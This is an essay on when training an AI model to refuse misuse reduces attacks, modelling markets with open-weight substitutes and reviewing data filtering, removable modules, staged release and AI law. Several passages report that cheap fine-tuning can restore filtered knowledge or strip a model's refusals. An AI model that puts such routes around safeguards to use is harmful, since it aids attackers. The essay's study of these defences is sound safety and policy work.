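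By contrast, Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if that act alone makes nobody worse off. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made him worse off, because he would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong.

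When two developers offer equally capable obedient models, either can say that the attacks would continue without its model, but most of the attacks would stop if both models refused. Parfit holds responsible only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This excludes a developer whose model is too weak to help with an attack, however obedient the model is.

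Parfit thought people should consider what others will do. In one of his examples, four rescuers are enough to save 100 trapped miners. Someone could be one of the four and claim a quarter of the credit, or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. If another rescuer is ready to fill the fourth place, they should go elsewhere, because the miners will survive either way. A developer could reason similarly about where to put its effort. If its refusals add nothing to other protections, its engineers might save more lives by helping hospitals secure their networks. But unlike the rescuer who goes elsewhere, who harms nobody, a developer that obeys an attacker takes part in the harm.

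A developer can therefore have good moral reasons to refuse even when its refusal barely reduces aggregate misuse. Similarly, a getaway driver is responsible for helping with a robbery even if the robbers had another driver waiting and refusing might not have prevented it. If the developer also wants fewer people to be harmed, it has to do more than refuse, such as persuade the other developer to refuse as well.

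## Market and release conditions under which refusal reduces misuse

A developer that trains its model to refuse may prevent most of the harm the model would have added, or almost none of it, depending on what the people it turns away can use instead. The earlier formula gives the number of expected attacks that model A's refusal prevents:

N(1 − j)[hA − d hB − (1 − d)h0]

Suppose, as before, that 1,000 misusers (N) would use A if it obeyed, and that a fifth of them (j = 0.2) get past its refusal. The expected number of attacks per person is 0.010 with A and 0.002 with no model, so an obedient A would lead to 10 attacks. The markets below differ only in d, the share of refused people who switch to another model, and hB, the expected number of attacks per person with that model.

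### Four markets

| Market | d | hB | Prevented because B is worse than A | Prevented because some people don't switch | Total prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An equally capable closed rival obeys | 0.95 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Open-weight models trail far behind | 0.6 | 0.003 | 5.60 | 0.32 | 5.92 |
| An open-weight model is nearly as capable but hard to run | 0.4 | 0.009 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 4.16 |
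| Open-weight models lack the dangerous knowledge | 0.6 | 0.002 | 6.40 | 0 | 6.40 |

The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured d or hB in a real market. The table can show which conditions matter but not how many attacks a refusal would prevent.

In the first market, refused misusers lose nothing by switching, and 95% of them switch. The refusal prevents attacks only by the remaining 5%, so the weakest-link argument is nearly correct here.

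In the second market, most refused misusers switch to a model that helps them barely more than having none. The refusal prevents attacks because the open-weight models lag behind A, so most of the gain disappears when they catch up. Suppose the figures are for one year, and after six months the open-weight models match A and 95% of refused misusers switch to them. The refusal then prevents 2.96 attacks in the first half of the year and 0.16 in the second. A newer version of A might restore the lead, but refusing would then withhold only the capability that the newer version adds.

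The open-weight model in the third market is a good substitute for anyone who can run it, but most of the misusers A refuses can't run it or don't bother to. This market is plausible because the largest open-weight models need many expensive chips. But a company could run a modified copy and sell access to everyone. If that raised d from 0.4 to 0.95, A's refusal would prevent 1.08 attacks instead of 4.16.

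In the fourth market, it doesn't matter who switches, because the other model helps an attacker no more than having no model. The refusal would prevent 6.40 attacks even if everyone switched, the most it can prevent when a fifth of misusers get past it. If nine in ten got past it, it would prevent 0.8. General improvements in open-weight models don't reduce this benefit, but it disappears if a developer leaves the dangerous knowledge in a model or someone puts it back.

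One developer can face several of these markets at once. Computer attacks looked like the second market until GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap, and for many targets they now look more like the third. The situation of a state agency with its own chips and engineers is closer to the first.

A developer can also change the market through its own release. If it trains A to refuse and then publishes the weights, misusers can switch to a copy of A modified to comply. Doing this in the second market makes it more like the third, and also gives a better model to people who were already using weaker open-weight ones.

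### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The fourth market requires open-weight models that lack the knowledge for an attack. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers could build such models by filtering the training data. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with most of the material related to biological threats removed. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, 8% to 9% of the total. In the looser version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and returned those it judged harmless to the training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

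The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with harmless multiple-choice biology questions that stand in for more sensitive material. The filtered models scored poorly on these questions but about as well as the ordinary model on everything else. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (pieces of words), more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

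That is a large relative improvement over a very weak starting point. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

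A filtered model can also use dangerous information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. Another defence, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous material, prevented this. But no model withstood further training combined with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find such documents could read them themselves, so the model would add less.

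Later research suggests that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents to lose less useful text. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to reducing computation by a factor of about 30. The token-filtered model did no better than guessing on medical exam questions, but the researchers could still train it to refuse medical requests. Kimi K3 has about 1,500 times as many parameters as their largest model, so it is unknown whether the trend continues to that size.

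The most discouraging result comes from models that work with proteins instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. As in the other studies, the filtered models got worse at the unwanted tasks and stayed about as good at the rest, and the effect was greater in larger models. But on one of the main tests, the researchers could be confident of a decline for only one family of viruses. They could also restore the lost performance of even the largest model for about $80 of computing time, and they estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone with suitable data.

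Filtering probably lasts longest where the missing material is hard to find. Maiwald and colleagues already had the sequences they had removed, which came from a public database. Practical knowledge that only a few specialists could write down would be much harder to replace. O'Brien and colleagues caution that nobody yet understands well how the effort of assembling such data relates to its effectiveness.

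Filtering keeps hB low for misusers who can't restore the knowledge themselves, but one capable group could restore it and publish the result. If that raised hB from 0.002 to 0.010 while d stayed at 0.6, A's refusal would prevent 2.56 attacks instead of 6.40. Filtering one open-weight model also doesn't stop misusers from using an equally capable unfiltered one.

Filtering suits biology better than cyberattacks. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* gives coding as an example of the conflict between safety and usefulness, because customers value the same skills that attackers want. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attacking and defending computers as an open problem for filtering. They also cite a study of gpt-oss in which one form of filtering was ineffective, and suggest that the details of how a developer filters may matter a great deal.

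### Models with removable parts

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a paper with authors from Anthropic and several universities, describes a way to avoid losing useful text along with the dangerous text. The developer trains a model so that a reserved set of its parameters absorbs a dangerous subject, then sets those parameters to zero, which removes most of that knowledge and little else.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. The researchers added small modules to a language model, each trained mainly on text about one subject, such as virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics. Removing a module disabled the model's abilities in that subject and left its other abilities nearly as good as before. The resulting model closely resembled one trained on filtered data, but a single training run could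 produce every combination of modules. For five combinations, this took a fifth as much training as five separate models.

A developer whose model keeps its virology knowledge in a removable module could publish the weights without that module and offer the complete model to vetted laboratories through its own service. The public would get most of the benefits of an open-weight model, while misusers refused by the service would find little help with viruses in the published version. A model trained on data with the virology filtered out couldn't serve the laboratories, because it would lack the knowledge they need.

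The researchers tested models of up to 5 billion parameters. They gave their simulated attacker only about half a million tokens to restore a missing subject, far fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect a better-equipped attacker to recover at least part of the subject. The modules are therefore no harder to replace than filtered data, and might be easier.

Developers might also want to remove hazardous knowledge from models they have already trained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving this knowledge into separate parts of an existing model and cutting those parts out before release. This could save the expense of retraining from scratch, but the method has to separate knowledge that is already mixed together in the model, which many earlier attempts have failed to do.

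In the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe curating and filtering training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after a model's release. They still recommend testing what a model can do after it has been deliberately retrained for harm, and strengthening society's defences, because prevention alone is unreliable once the weights are public.

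### Staged and tiered release

A developer can wait to publish a model's weights after finishing it. Casper and colleagues recommend considering a period of partial access first, during which the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or its plans.

If publishing A's weights made the second market as bad as the first, refusal would prevent 0.32 attacks a year instead of 5.92. Delaying publication by six months would therefore prevent 2.8 attacks, assuming nobody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. The developer can also use the time to improve the model's safeguards, and defenders can use it to prepare.

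Tiered release would make a model's openness depend on how dangerous it is. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks, with stricter conditions for more capable models. A later article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel), suggests that only verified users might get the weights of some future models, for approved purposes. A hospital could then adapt a powerful model on its own machines without the weights being made public. However, a single verified user could leak the weights, and the developer would be unable to recall them.

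Both proposals need a common standard. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another freely publishes a similar one after minimal evaluation. In 2025, OpenAI delayed gpt-oss to run extra tests. Petropoulos and colleagues report that within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Those companies may have tested their models privately, but outsiders had no way to check.

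### Duties for hosting sites and companies that run models

Hosting sites can already remove modified models, and companies that run models can screen their customers. Requiring them by law to do so would matter most in the third market, where d stays at 0.4 because large models are difficult to run.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that liability can give companies a reason to take such precautions. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes businesses that deploy modified models responsible for defects, and Gomes would also hold platforms liable for hosting deployments that nobody has verified. Large cloud companies have assets and reputations to lose, but people who upload modified models anonymously don't, so liability would mostly affect the companies that give those people an audience.

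These duties would hardly affect small models, which misusers can run on their own computers. A host in a country without the rule could take some of the business, although misusers would have to find and trust it. Hosts could also end up blocking defenders, as closed models did at Hugging Face. If hosts required identification and kept records, security teams could keep using modified models, though with less privacy. A complete ban on those models would stop security teams as well as attackers.

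### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. In a post Anthropic published that month, Amodei argued that a ban would not reduce misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and proposed three other measures.

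The first measure is mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The other two are tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China and action against large-scale distillation. In the formula, testing could stop a release that would raise hB, while the other two measures would slow the improvement of models not subject to American law. Amodei supports the chip controls mainly because he fears authoritarian governments with superior AI, and he treats the controls' effect on misuse as an indirect benefit.

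The companies behind the July letter, which NVIDIA published, accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they oppose prohibition and warn that "premature restrictions" would push innovation overseas. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many independent researchers can find and fix flaws in a model whose weights are public. They add that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that a few closed providers would be single points of failure.

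Amodei doubts that wider access generally favours defenders. He worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The letter's best example is cybersecurity, where a defender can use the same model to find and fix a flaw. Both sides could be right about the harm they emphasise, because an open-weight model might reduce successful attacks on well-maintained software and still raise the risk from biological weapons.

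The two sides also agree that models should be tested. The signatories want rigorous evaluation, and Amodei says that testing should determine whether open models pose extra risk, instead of anyone deciding in advance. They disagree about what should happen before the evidence is in. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which could mean acting only after misuse occurs, while Amodei wants the tests to come first. Because nobody can recall published weights, testing first is safer for harms as severe as a pandemic. For harms that society can absorb and learn from, waiting for evidence of harm could avoid needless restrictions.

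Gomes rejects the choice between openness and restriction. He argues that if governments restrict open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, people will use unofficial tools, depend on foreign cloud companies or move to providers outside Western regulation. Only 39 countries have public cloud regions, so downloading models is one of the few ways much of the world can build its own AI capacity. He also thinks restrictions don't address the real weakness, which is that people can cheaply retrain a model to remove its safeguards. Researchers did this to a closed OpenAI model for less than $0.20, using the company's own customisation service.

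His evidence of displacement is indirect. It includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not how many misusers would find another model. An employee who uses a prohibited chatbot to finish a report is not a misuser. The comparison with OpenAI's service also omits that OpenAI can inspect how customers customise its models and shut that service down, but has no such control over a downloaded copy.

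Gomes proposes governing the hardware instead. Chips could verify and report what they are running, large unverified workloads could be limited, and an international body could oversee the system as the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear materials. This might cover private data centres that hosting duties don't. But older chips lack these features, and Gomes acknowledges that checks at this scale would raise serious questions about civil liberties. Governing hardware would also do little about models small enough to run on a laptop.

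The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving American developers the exemption from competition law that they want so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This could draw businesses away from Chinese models, but it wouldn't by itself reduce misuse, because adding a safer model leaves a misuser's best option unchanged.

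### What current law requires

The EU's AI Act applies to both open-weight and closed models, and many of its duties depend on how much computation a developer used for training. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes the model poses a systemic risk and gives its developer additional duties.

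Publishing a model under a free and open-source licence can exempt its developer from some of the AI Act's duties. But PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* notes that the exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk, or models whose developers charge for commercial use. The most capable open-weight models on the European market should therefore still face the systemic-risk rules.

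The rules for people who modify models are much looser. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original amount is unknown, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Anyone who exceeds this threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model must meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*).

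Almost nobody who weakens a model's safeguards will come near this threshold. In *Deep Ignorance*, even the longest attempt to restore filtered knowledge used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and so roughly that share of the computation. Removing refusals usually takes far less computation. The Commission expects few current modifications to qualify, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

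The high threshold sensibly spares a small business that adapts a model for its customers from the duties of a major developer. But computation is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is, and Gomes calls the result a regulatory blind spot. A rule based on what a modification does, such as whether it removes safeguards from a highly capable model, would address the problem more directly, but it would be harder to enforce because someone would have to test the modified models. Criminal law still applies to people who use a modified model to commit crimes, whether or not they count as providers.

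American federal rules are voluntary and focus on closed models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to create a framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order rules out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Ramkumar (2026) reported in August that the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported that open models are exempt, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

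The closed American models were the most capable at hacking when officials wrote the framework, so reviewing them first made some sense. But if officials could review only one kind of model before release, the case for reviewing open-weight models would be stronger once they were similarly capable, because their release cannot be undone.

The American AI Security Act, introduced in Congress in November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and could recommend changes that developers would generally have to make. Stanciuc (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, that OpenAI had also asked for mandatory tests that depend on a model's capabilities. Democrats won majorities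 in both chambers in November, but at the start of December it was still unclear what AI legislation would follow, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues describe them as mostly about matters such as content control and users' rights. The stricter *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai developed with the safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends that developers act at lower levels of dangerous capability for open-weight models than for closed ones, because they can't rely on monitoring or bans once the weights are released. Following the framework is voluntary for Chinese developers.

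### When one capable supplier stays outside the rules

Suppose five developers offer equally capable models and each is the first choice of 200 of the 1,000 misusers. A law makes four of the models refuse. Of the 800 people who would have used those four, a fifth get past the refusals and the other 640 are turned away. If 95% of those 640 move to the remaining obedient model, the law prevents only 0.26 attacks. That is 4% of the 6.40 attacks that refusal would prevent if the fifth model refused too and the same fifth of misusers could get past any of the five.

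The result is very different if the supplier outside the law is far behind. If its model were only as useful as the open-weight ones in the second market, all 1,000 misusers would prefer the other four, and the law would prevent 5.92 attacks. A law therefore needs to cover every developer whose model is good enough for the harm in question, but no others. That may be a handful of companies for advanced biology, but for fraud it would be far too many to regulate one by one.

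An American law would probably leave capable suppliers beyond its reach. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, which sends customers' requests to different AI models. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of OpenRouter's American usage. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of all AI users, and its data leaves out people who run models themselves, but Chinese models are clearly easy to get in the United States. Another bill in Congress, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep them off government devices. That might protect the government from a compromised model, but it wouldn't stop people from downloading Chinese models and misusing them.

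For this reason, Amodei says mandatory testing would have to be global and include the Chinese government. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. Testing would also have to lead to action, such as filtering the model further or keeping its weights closed, since publishing a test result doesn't make a dangerous model less useful to an attacker.

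Partial agreement can still make the next refusal more valuable. In the example with five equal suppliers, the first developer to refuse prevents 0.06 attacks, while the fifth prevents another 6.14. A government that has already restricted its own developers therefore has much more to gain from persuading the remaining supplier, and it can offer those same restrictions in return.
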